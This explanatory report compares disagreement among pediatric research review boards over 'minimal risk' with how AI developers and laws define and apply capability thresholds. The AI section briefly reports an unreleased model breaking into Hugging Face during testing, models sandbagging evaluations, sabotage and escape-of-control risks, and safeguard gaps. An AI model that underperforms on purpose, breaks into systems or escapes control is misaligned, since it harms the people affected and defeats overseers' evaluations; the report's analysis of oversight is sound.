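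People may well find it easier to say which of two studies is riskier than to say whether either one crosses a threshold. But the survey is limited evidence for this, because it compared the average rankings of groups, which can match even when individuals disagree widely. It also didn't ask about children or about any category with legal consequences. Several respondents commented that their answers depended on details of the study that the questionnaire left out.

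In recent studies that ask about minimal risk, experts still disagree. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk through software* (2024) asked a panel of board experts about research that only analyzes existing records and involves no children or physical procedures. The experts differed on whether it raised any concerns. One participant thought that conservative institutions might rate a study of sensitive, identifiable records above minimal risk, while other institutions would call it minimal.

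Nobody appears to have repeated the 2002 survey on research with children, although its questions could be asked in a short phone call. American researchers have since surveyed board chairs on other subjects. *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) asked chairs at leading medical schools and hospitals how they weigh risks and benefits in the first trials of new treatments, and found no earlier national survey on that subject.

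Unplanned comparisons between review boards are also becoming rarer. Under the single-board rule, which *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* (2022) discusses, 31 hospitals no longer make 31 separate decisions on the same protocol. The agreement rate of 36% for the skin test is 24 years old, and there is no newer figure.

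## Why boards disagree and what has been tried

Boards at 31 hospitals reviewed the same cystic fibrosis protocol, and their ratings ranged from minimal to high risk. They may have interpreted the rules differently, had different information about the risks, or weighed those risks differently. A few studies hold one of these factors constant, which helps to separate the causes.

### Words, data and values

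Missing data cannot fully explain the disagreement. Shah and colleagues gave the chairs the exact risk of death in one drug study, and the chairs' answers still fell into all three risk categories. Some chairs may have misjudged the dangers of daily life, but more research on the drug would not have made them agree.

Undefined words are a more obvious cause of disagreement, though the German survey suggests that vague American wording is not the only cause. John Lantos, a physician and former associate chair of a review board, said in *"Minimal risk" poses ethical issues to IRB, investigators* that people widely accept the daily-life standard but "no one knows how to operationalize that definition".

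For some procedures the data are poor. *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, 2010) collected published estimates for liver biopsy in adults. The risk of death ranged from 0 to 40 per 100,000, and that of bleeding that requires a transfusion from 160 to 733. Two boards could therefore reach different verdicts because they relied on different studies. But the same review found considerable data on MRI scans and lumbar punctures, and in 2002 the chairs still split almost evenly over whether an unsedated MRI scan was minimal risk. Participants in the conference behind *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* thought that boards seldom based their decisions on data even when they could.

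People also disagree about how much a given risk matters. Wendler's group asked children and parents whether the child should join a study that would not benefit the child. According to Relias Media's *Pediatric enrollment challenges*, 71% of the children and 72% of the parents would accept a risk of headache, while 42% of the children and 18% of the parents would accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The respondents were given the same figure and had no regulation to interpret, so their answers probably reflect different values or different ideas of what one in a million means.

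### Intuition, knowledge and precedent

Rid and colleagues think that boards mostly judge risk by intuition, which makes familiar procedures seem safer than they are. An allergist who performs skin tests every day may see one as trivial, while a psychiatrist on the same board may not. Boards also have little time to check their intuitions. Rid and colleagues cite figures suggesting that American boards had as little as eight minutes to review a new protocol. Relying on intuition is a plausible cause of disagreement, but the evidence for it comes mainly from psychology experiments on other topics.

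Some board members do not know the rules well. *Knowledge of Regulations Governing Pediatric Research*, by Stroustrup, Kornetsky and Joffe, reports a survey of five boards at children's hospitals and similar institutions, which 41 of the 71 eligible members answered. Five multiple-choice questions covered risk categories, parental permission and assent, and the median score was one out of five. A quarter of the respondents got nothing right, and 60% got even the easiest question wrong.

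About two-thirds of the board members described themselves as well or very well prepared to decide whether a risk was a minor increase over minimal, but those who felt better prepared did not score significantly higher. Scores also had no detectable connection with years on a board or the number of protocols reviewed.

The pilot was small, and members could not look anything up, though they could at a real meeting. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been defensible readings of vague rules. Ignorance probably explains some bad decisions, such as counting payment as a direct benefit. It explains less of the 2002 disagreement over risk, because those respondents were all chairs, and in the pilot, chairs knew more than other members. Studying the rules also would not tell a member how much risk "minor" allows.

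Boards also have few past decisions to consult. A court applying a word like "reasonable" can look at how earlier judges applied it, but a review board mostly sees its own files. OHRP's website links to the full papers of federal referrals since 2002, but in 2011 it lacked the short summaries that the participants in *Overcoming burdens* wanted. They cited as a model the journal *IRB: A Review of Human Subjects Research*, which regularly published case studies in its first years.

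### Whether disagreement is a fault

Stroustrup and her coauthors report that the Institute of Medicine considers some causes of variation legitimate, including limited data, imprecise rules and reasonable differences of interpretation. It considers poor training harder to justify. Variation with a legitimate cause can still expose children to too much risk.

The best argument for local discretion is that risk varies from place to place. In its 2002 report *Clarifying Specific Portion of 45 CFR 46 Subpart D*, the National Human Research Protections Advisory Committee (NHRPAC), SACHRP's predecessor, advised boards to consider the research team's skill, the setting, and social or cultural factors that could make a study more dangerous for a particular group. SACHRP later gave the example of a spinal tap, which is generally safer in a well-equipped emergency department than in an office. State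 laws also differ, for instance on when teenagers can get medical care without a parent's permission.

Local review by several boards also makes an objection to a doubtful study more likely. Two boards approved the smallpox vaccine trial for preschoolers, and it reached national review only because a third did not. But objections can also cause delays. One board had doubts about the oral insulin trial and held up that site for six months before approving the study.

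One objection to these arguments is that a child's level of protection should not depend on the hospital. The argument from local facts does not really answer this. Local facts, such as a more experienced team at one hospital, can justify different results when two boards apply the same limit, but they do not justify applying different limits to the same team and procedure. The chairs in the 2002 survey all heard the same descriptions, so local facts cannot explain their disagreement unless each chair was picturing their own hospital.

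SACHRP wanted American researchers to apply the American standard of minimal risk in every country, however dangerous the children's surroundings. By the same reasoning, the limit on risk for a child should not depend on how lenient the local board is.

### When boards agree

As with blood draws in toddlers, boards might agree about lumbar punctures and still be wrong. In 2002, about four in five chairs rated a lumbar puncture without sedation in a healthy child as more than a minor increase over minimal risk, but NHRPAC's list from the same year classed a single lumbar puncture as a minor increase. Either most of the chairs or the government's advisers were wrong, unless the chairs were assuming a less skilled doctor.

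Boards could also share a bias. *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards* (2006) states that the risks of daily life are typically greater than the risks boards allow in research. If so, boards could all agree and still apply a stricter standard than the one in the regulations.

Public opinion offers a limited outside check. In a survey published in 2022, Schupmann, Li and Wendler gave each of 1,658 American adults one of four hypothetical scenarios that varied in risk and social value. Relias Media's *IRBs Determine Acceptable Risk for Pediatric Studies* reports that 84.5% thought it could be appropriate to expose children to risk to benefit others. About 91% approved of blood draws and 69% of a bone marrow biopsy, and 60.9% would accept somewhat higher risks for a greater potential benefit, such as a possible cure for cancer.

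About half supported trials with more serious risks, including a 1% chance of death for children who already had a short life expectancy, if the research could extend the lives of future patients. That chance is a thousand times the risk in the drug study that most chairs put in the highest category. The two results are not directly comparable, because the chairs were applying a legal category and the public was judging what was acceptable. Still, Wendler suspects boards turn down studies partly because they underestimate public support, though he says he is not sure.

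Only a quarter of the respondents would have enrolled their own child in the trial with the 1% risk. Many people apparently accept risks for other people's children that they would refuse for their own, which is a good reason not to set the limit by opinion poll.

### Lists of classified procedures

The simplest remedy is to tell boards which category each common procedure belongs in. NHRPAC's 2002 report did this for about twenty procedures, from collecting saliva to taking an organ biopsy. It classified an MRI scan as generally minimal risk without sedation and generally a minor increase over minimal risk with sedation.

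For other procedures, the list could give only the factors that determine the category. NHRPAC thought that a catheter left in a vein could fall into any of the three risk categories, depending on the child's age, how long it stayed in, how much blood researchers took and where they did the study. An injection could too, depending on what was in the syringe. Repeating a procedure can also change its category. In one of NHRPAC's examples, researchers want a bone marrow sample every month for a year from children with leukemia. NHRPAC advised boards to reject the study, even if some families were willing, because so many samples would exceed a minor increase.

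In 2005, SACHRP listed the procedures of an ordinary checkup but warned that any of them could exceed minimal risk in some studies. It also put "much effort" into concrete examples of a minor increase over minimal risk before settling for general criteria. It later published worked cases in an appendix on understanding minimal risk. The first is an hour-long interview about end-of-life decisions at a cancer center.

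None of this was binding, and NHRPAC said that its tables were not "definitive guidance". Nobody seems to have measured whether boards that used the lists agreed more often. An unofficial list does little for a board that has not read it or does not feel bound by it. In the oral insulin trial, a board worried that the glucose tolerance test would be dangerous, five years after NHRPAC had classified it as minimal risk.

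The conference behind *Overcoming burdens* wanted OHRP and the FDA to adopt SACHRP's interpretations and publish examples. It also suggested that medical societies write short guides to the risks of common procedures, and that national or regional panels of pediatric experts advise boards in remote meetings. With a guide to the glucose test, the researchers might not have needed to compare it with a soft drink. Of the 55 participants who responded to the draft, 28 approved it, 25 abstained and two dissented. Those who abstained included all ten OHRP and FDA representatives, who cited conflicts of interest.

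### Experts and training

The Institute of Medicine recommended in 2004 that at least three people with expertise in children's health and research attend any meeting at which a board reviews a study with children. Together, they should cover clinical care, child development and research ethics. A board that could not find three such people could send the protocol to another board that had them, while still checking for local problems. The Institute also wanted federal law to require oversight of all clinical research with children, whoever paid for it.

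The federal rules did not explicitly require a pediatric expert then. *Clearing Muddy Waters*, by Duenas, Wilfond and Johnson, notes that the rules on children went more than 35 years without evaluation or substantive revision. It is unclear whether pediatric experts would make boards more consistent. In the 2002 survey, chairs whose boards included a pediatrician classified procedures much as other chairs did. Experts may help in other ways, for example by noticing that a dose is wrong for an infant.

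Training has slightly better support. In the pilot by Stroustrup and her coauthors, members who had attended lectures or had training specific to children scored higher. However, the researchers tested about a dozen characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, and keen members may simply attend more lectures.

A program in Nepal tested ethics committee members before and after training. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge* (2026) reports that more than a third did not know afterwards that committees include members from outside the institution. Scores went down on the question of whether even minimal-risk studies need approval. The rules are evidently hard to teach, and neither study examined whether trained members classify risks more consistently.

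### Comparing harms step by step

Rid and colleagues proposed a more ambitious remedy, the systematic evaluation of research risks. A committee lists every harm a procedure could cause and places each on a seven-level scale, from negligible (a bruise) to catastrophic (death). It then estimates how likely each harm is and compares that with the likelihood of an equally bad harm in some acceptable activity. If every harm is about as likely as its counterpart or less likely, the procedure is no riskier than the activity.

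They tried the method on two procedures, using sports, car travel and other parts of ordinary life for comparison. The table shows some of their estimates per 100,000 people.

| Size of harm | Ordinary life | Allergy skin test | Liver biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Common cold: 22,000 | Mild allergic reaction: 11 to 30 | Anxiety beforehand: 31,000 |
| Moderate | Broken bone in a surfing contest: 70 | Moderate allergic reaction: 2 to 5 | Bleeding that requires a transfusion: 160 to 733 |
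| Significant | Torn knee ligament in sports practice: 8 | Reaction that requires a breathing tube: 2 to 5 | Perforated gallbladder: 12 to 22 |
| Catastrophic | Death on a riskier car trip: 0.2 | Death: about 0 (one reported case) | Death: 0 to 40 |

On these figures, the skin test is minimal risk and the liver biopsy is not. This supports the 43 chairs who rated the skin test minimal risk in 2002, though the medical estimates are for adults and the survey was about an 11-year-old.

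Replacing the surfing contest with a more typical daily activity would not change much. Wendler and colleagues' figure for broken bones in basketball is 18 per 100,000 times played, well above the risk of a moderate allergic reaction. The comparison with a torn ligament is closer. A committee that thought sports practice too risky a yardstick could reach the opposite conclusion. The method has no rule for choosing activities, so the argument over what counts as daily life would become an argument over which activities to use for comparison.

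The method does show whether reviewers disagree about how bad a reaction is, which they need to discuss, or about how often it happens, which they need better data to settle. In the trial run, four physicians, a nurse and a philosopher classified the harms independently. They rarely disagreed, and when they did, it was usually by no more than one level. That is encouraging, but rating harms on a scale is an easier test than deciding as a committee what the rules allow. Rid and colleagues acknowledged that they still had to test the method with trained committees.

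They expected regional or national committees, rather than every hospital, to do this work and set a default rating for each procedure. Local boards would ask only whether their own circumstances justified a different rating. The United States does not appear to have set up such committees. Without them, a board with eight minutes per protocol is unlikely to research the 18 harms that the method identified for a liver biopsy.

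### Structured deliberation

Rossi and Nelson doubted that any fixed set of risks could define minimal risk and put more trust in how a board reasons. On their account, a good judgment is well informed, free of bias, consistent with the board's other ethical beliefs and stable when members reflect on it. This standard suits a question that is partly moral, but meeting it takes more than a vote after a short discussion.

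The cystic fibrosis study showed that deliberation alone does not guarantee agreement between boards. Two careful boards could each reach a stable, well-informed judgment and still disagree because they weigh risks differently. The proposal might improve individual decisions more than consistency between boards, but no trial appears to have compared boards that used it with boards that did not.

### One board for many hospitals

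One remedy regulators adopted on a large scale was to use a single review board for studies conducted at several sites. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, proposed making this the norm for studies it funds. According to Medtech Insight's *NIH Proposes Using Single IRB to Streamline Research*, the aim was to reduce duplicated work and speed up research. The NIH policy took effect in 2018, and in 2020 the Common Rule extended a similar requirement to most federally funded research conducted at more than one American site.

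The requirement to use a single review board still doesn't cover privately funded drug trials. HIT Consultant reported in June 2026 that each hospital in such a trial typically reviews the same protocol itself, and that trials take well over 160 days to start. The FDA wants to extend the requirement to these trials, but in July Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) still described this as a "potential rulemaking". Formal rulemaking can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026). The change is part of HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan intended mainly to keep early clinical research from moving abroad.

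Suppose again that each board rates the allergy skin test as a randomly chosen board chair from the 2002 survey would. Each board would then have a 71% chance of finding that the test poses no more than a minor increase over minimal risk. On this assumption, the table compares five hospitals that each use their own board with five that share one.

| | Five boards | One shared board |
|---|---|---|
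| Chance that all five hospitals find the risk low enough | 18% | 71% |
| Chance that at least one board finds it too high | 82% | 29% |
| Average number of hospitals that find it low enough | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the skin test is safe enough, the shared board is a great improvement, because it makes the study about four times as likely to go ahead at all five hospitals. If the test is too risky, the shared board lowers the chance that any board notices from 82% to 29%, and when it misses the problem, children at all five hospitals bear the risk. The average number of hospitals that get the answer right is the same with a shared board as with separate boards.

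A shared board could be more accurate if it had better experts or more practice with similar studies, and the Institute of Medicine has advised sending protocols to boards with the right expertise. But the 2002 survey found no sign that busier boards rated risk differently, and the Dutch central committee was not always consistent with itself. If sponsors can choose the board, they have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

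No published evaluation appears to test whether single boards classify risks to children more accurately than local boards did. Researchers could test this by sending a sample of approved protocols to a second board without revealing the first board's decision.

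## What AI capability thresholds say

A review board applies categories that the government wrote. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind, mostly write their own thresholds, so the wording differs from company to company and can change within months. California, New York and the European Union have since added thresholds by law.

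### The thresholds at three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The newest complete version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* appears to be from April 2025, and OpenAI is replacing it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thought the framework fit the systems it was building. In that breach, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. The Google DeepMind column is based on the third version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025.

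| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the work without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
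| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress runs at "double the rate" | High: is worth a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research agent, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Speeds AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost |

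OpenAI's two categories, High and Critical, differ in the kind of danger as well as its size. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could open "unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI dropped its low and medium categories in the April 2025 revision, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, so models below High no longer have a category.

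The same label can require different safeguards for different capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a High rating for biology requires security controls and, for outside users, protections against misuse, while a High rating for AI self-improvement requires only security controls. It also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. This omission mattered more in September 2026, when OpenAI first placed a model in the Critical category, than it had in 2025.

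The companies don't cover the same dangers either. A model that could break into well-protected systems by itself would fall in OpenAI's highest cyberattack category, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for that ability. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework.

Anthropic has one threshold that depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that an organization relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. Testing the model alone therefore can't show whether it crosses the threshold. The same model could cross it inside an AI company, where it might influence how its successors are trained, but not as a homework helper.

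### What a reviewer has to judge

Most of the thresholds in the table describe what a model can do. To apply OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack, a reviewer has to decide which systems count as well protected, how many of them count as "many", and how much human help is too much. The reviewer must also infer from tests what the model could do with better tools or a more determined user. A model may score low because it lacks the ability, because the testers failed to bring it out, or because the model underperformed on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging.

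Definitions can reduce disagreement. Anthropic gives examples for several terms in its threshold for novel weapons. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Without the model, it would need expertise that only hundreds of people worldwide have, and the weapons could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold for known weapons is less specific. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background, but it doesn't define how much help is "significant".

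Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattack depend on how much harm a model adds, which is harder to measure than ability. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt an attack, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year. If a model triples each group's chance of success, it adds 400 expected deaths a year. A reviewer can learn something about the tripling by testing the model, but needs other sources for the number of groups, their initial chance of success and the number of people an attack would kill. Because of this, two reviewers who agreed completely about the model could still disagree tenfold about the harm.

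Added harm also depends on what a model is compared with. If rival models already offer the same help, a new one may seem to add nothing, and each release would make the next look safer. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for novel weapons by comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI measures biological help against the tools available in 2021. A fixed date stops the limit from rising along with the danger people already face, as the healthy child does in the uniform reading of minimal risk.

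Other thresholds concern how much AI speeds up AI progress, and the three companies set them at different levels. If AI tripled the rate of progress, that would meet Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but not OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold increase. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a tripling was "substantial", the term in its threshold.

Thresholds based on computing power use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or small piece of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The reviewer still has to decide what to include, such as later fine-tuning, but two people with the same records and counting rule should get nearly the same answer, and they would agree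 far less closely on any of the other thresholds.

### "Double the rate of progress"

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. The second test requires separate judgments about whether the acceleration is dramatic and whether automation is probably among the reasons for it.

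Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two ordinary years' progress in one year. In its example, a developer's computing power triples in an ordinary year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means reaching 81-fold in one year. An 18-fold gain, twice the ordinary 9-fold, would equal only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress.

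The example also shows why doubling researchers' productivity differs from doubling the pace of progress in overall capabilities. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms and computing power still triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in overall capabilities, not productivity, after readers noted that the earlier wording could mean either.

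The policy does not name a single measure of overall capabilities. Effective scaleup is an input to progress, while a benchmark score is an output, and some points on a benchmark may be harder to gain than others. If a model goes from 40% to 60% on one test and from 90% to 95% on another, someone has to decide how much progress that represents before asking whether the rate of progress has doubled.

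Anthropic can find that the doubling has happened or that it will. An outsider with access could check the results behind an observed doubling, but an expected one rests on forecasts, which outsiders may not see. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives a good reason to allow forecasts. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already done, so a company that waited for proof would act late. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied on expectation and did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it foresaw.

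To meet the threshold, progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to its research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. If Anthropic expected a 9-fold yearly gain but had once sustained a 12-fold one, the threshold would be a 144-fold yearly gain, which is two years of progress at the 12-fold rate.

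The expected rate is a guess about what would happen without AI, since Anthropic's researchers do use it. The observed rate is more certain, but someone has to judge when AI's contributions became significant. If the baseline includes a period when AI was already helping, it will be too high, and the threshold will be harder to reach.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the test to address another problem. Suppose a company's progress would have slowed to a 3-fold gain a year without AI, but AI has kept it at 9-fold. A 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains, so progress is double what it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway acceleration. That makes sense if runaway acceleration is the danger, but it also means that AI could account for half of a company's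 progress without the company meeting the threshold.

**Attribution.** It must be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. In Anthropic's example, a company that increased its computing power 27-fold while algorithms improved at their usual threefold rate would reach a combined 81-fold increase without meeting the test. Real cases will involve a mix of causes. "Plausible" sets a low standard of proof, but "substantially" is not quantified. A reviewer must also find that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

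Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it had been crossed by early November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it had been crossed by July.

### From safety levels to risk reports

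Until 2026, Anthropic's policy imposed a fixed set of conditions when a model crossed a capability threshold, as the rules on research with children do when a study moves up a risk category. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) organized these conditions into AI Safety Levels, which were sets of technical and operational safeguards. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

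Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, changed both the conditions and the commitment. Anthropic had come to see a list of controls for future models as "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, and uses the old levels only to describe protections already in place. In October 2024, the company had already replaced tests specified in advance with a general case that a model was far enough from a threshold, because it thought fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms.

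The arguments appear in risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, what protections they have and how much risk remains, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about sabotage on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If a report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

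Version 3.0 also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, the company plans ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of Claude's behavior. Under the much more demanding industry recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor insiders with full access, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

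Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but any developer can make it, and if all of them do, nobody follows the recommendations. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by committing to delay development as needed under either of two conditions. The first is that it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model. The second is that it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and it cannot yet match them. Both conditions require knowledge of rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

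Anthropic lists its own goals in a separate roadmap, as public targets that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Some are specific enough to check. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed this goal on October 6, almost three months early.

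Crossing the automated-research threshold still has some fixed consequences. The model becomes "highly capable" under the policy, and if a risk report covering it leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must examine the report. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. But the main safeguard is now the quality of an argument. An outsider could check whether a company had installed the controls on a list, whereas the strength of an argument is another matter of judgment, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like. Reviewers who agree that a model has crossed a threshold may therefore disagree about whether the developer has done enough.

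### Thresholds set by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

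The numbers make the size of the harm clear, but a reviewer still has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable" and whether the model's contribution would be "material". SB 53 also lets companies set their own capability thresholds, though developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they define and assess them.

OpenAI and Anthropic use similar words for much larger harms than Californian law does. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with the Californian definition in a separate document. An attack that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under Californian law but far smaller than the harms that either company's own policy mainly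 covers. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* is closer to the law, because its definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, the same four crimes that SB 53 lists.

The EU's AI Act mainly classifies AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Companies must disclose that some other systems, including chatbots, are AI, and most systems have no special requirements. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even though a far more capable model that drafts emails is not. The Act also relies on a vague word, because a company can argue that its system is not high-risk if it poses no "significant" risk of harm.

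General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that used fewer. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers of these models to define their own capability-based risk tiers for weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

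SB 53 has a higher threshold and no such flexibility. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

A compute threshold that is easy to apply can also be set at the wrong level. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power, so one of the most capable models in the world could fall under a fixed limit. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of its models from that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California does not count a model below its limit as a frontier model, however capable it is, although a company with one model above the limit is still a frontier developer. The European presumption covers models above 10²⁵ operations,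 and below that the Commission would have to judge what the model can do.

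## How AI thresholds have been applied

Developers usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one of their thresholds. In two of the best-known decisions of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards without concluding that their models had crossed a threshold.

### Placing a model higher as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards it had not used before. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out this ability in earlier models. It could neither rule it out nor confirm it in Opus 4, so it applied the extra security and the filters on weapons questions while it continued testing. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day,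 stayed at the lower level.

OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-5 in August 2025. It put the version that reasons at length before answering in its High category for biology and chemistry, which it defined as covering models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

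In 1977, the National Commission similarly told review boards to use the stricter categories for any study they could not show to be minimal risk. The approach is cautious, and it adds little work for a developer if its safeguards are ready. But outsiders learn little about a model placed this way, because one that barely raised suspicion is put in the same category as one far past the threshold.

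A higher category also protects people only if the safeguards are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. The company downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Better classification would not have prevented this, since the failure came after the company had decided which safeguards it needed.

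### Results just below a threshold

In two of Anthropic's uplift trials on biological weapons, people did 1.82 and 1.97 times as well with a model's help. The company had set its threshold at 2. The samples were small, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals to show how much the results might have changed with different participants.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each group had ten people, and the average score was 30 out of 100 without the model and 59 with it. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about 1.4 to 2.8. The trial would be good evidence that the model helped, but nearly useless for deciding whether it doubled scores. The researchers would need more than 5,000 people in each group to tell a true uplift of 1.97 from one of 2.

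How hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities can matter as much as the sample. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found, among other lapses, that some tests had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model completes a task on 20% of attempts, a user who can make ten attempts and recognize a good result will succeed about 89% of the time. A team that scores single attempts could therefore place the model well below a 50% threshold, while a team that scores the best of ten could place it well above.

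Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. It also admitted that it had designed one set of tests without the safety margin its policy called for, which was supposed to cover a sixfold scaleup. It could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide whether the model could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, and concluded that it could not.

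Those 16 people knew the job and had used the model, unlike most outsiders. But they worked for the company whose model they were judging, and the group was small. Even if all 16 had answered no, a random sample of that size could not rule out that one in six of their colleagues would have answered yes.

Anthropic acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible precaution, because crossing the threshold would mainly have required a similar written argument about the dangers of a misaligned model.

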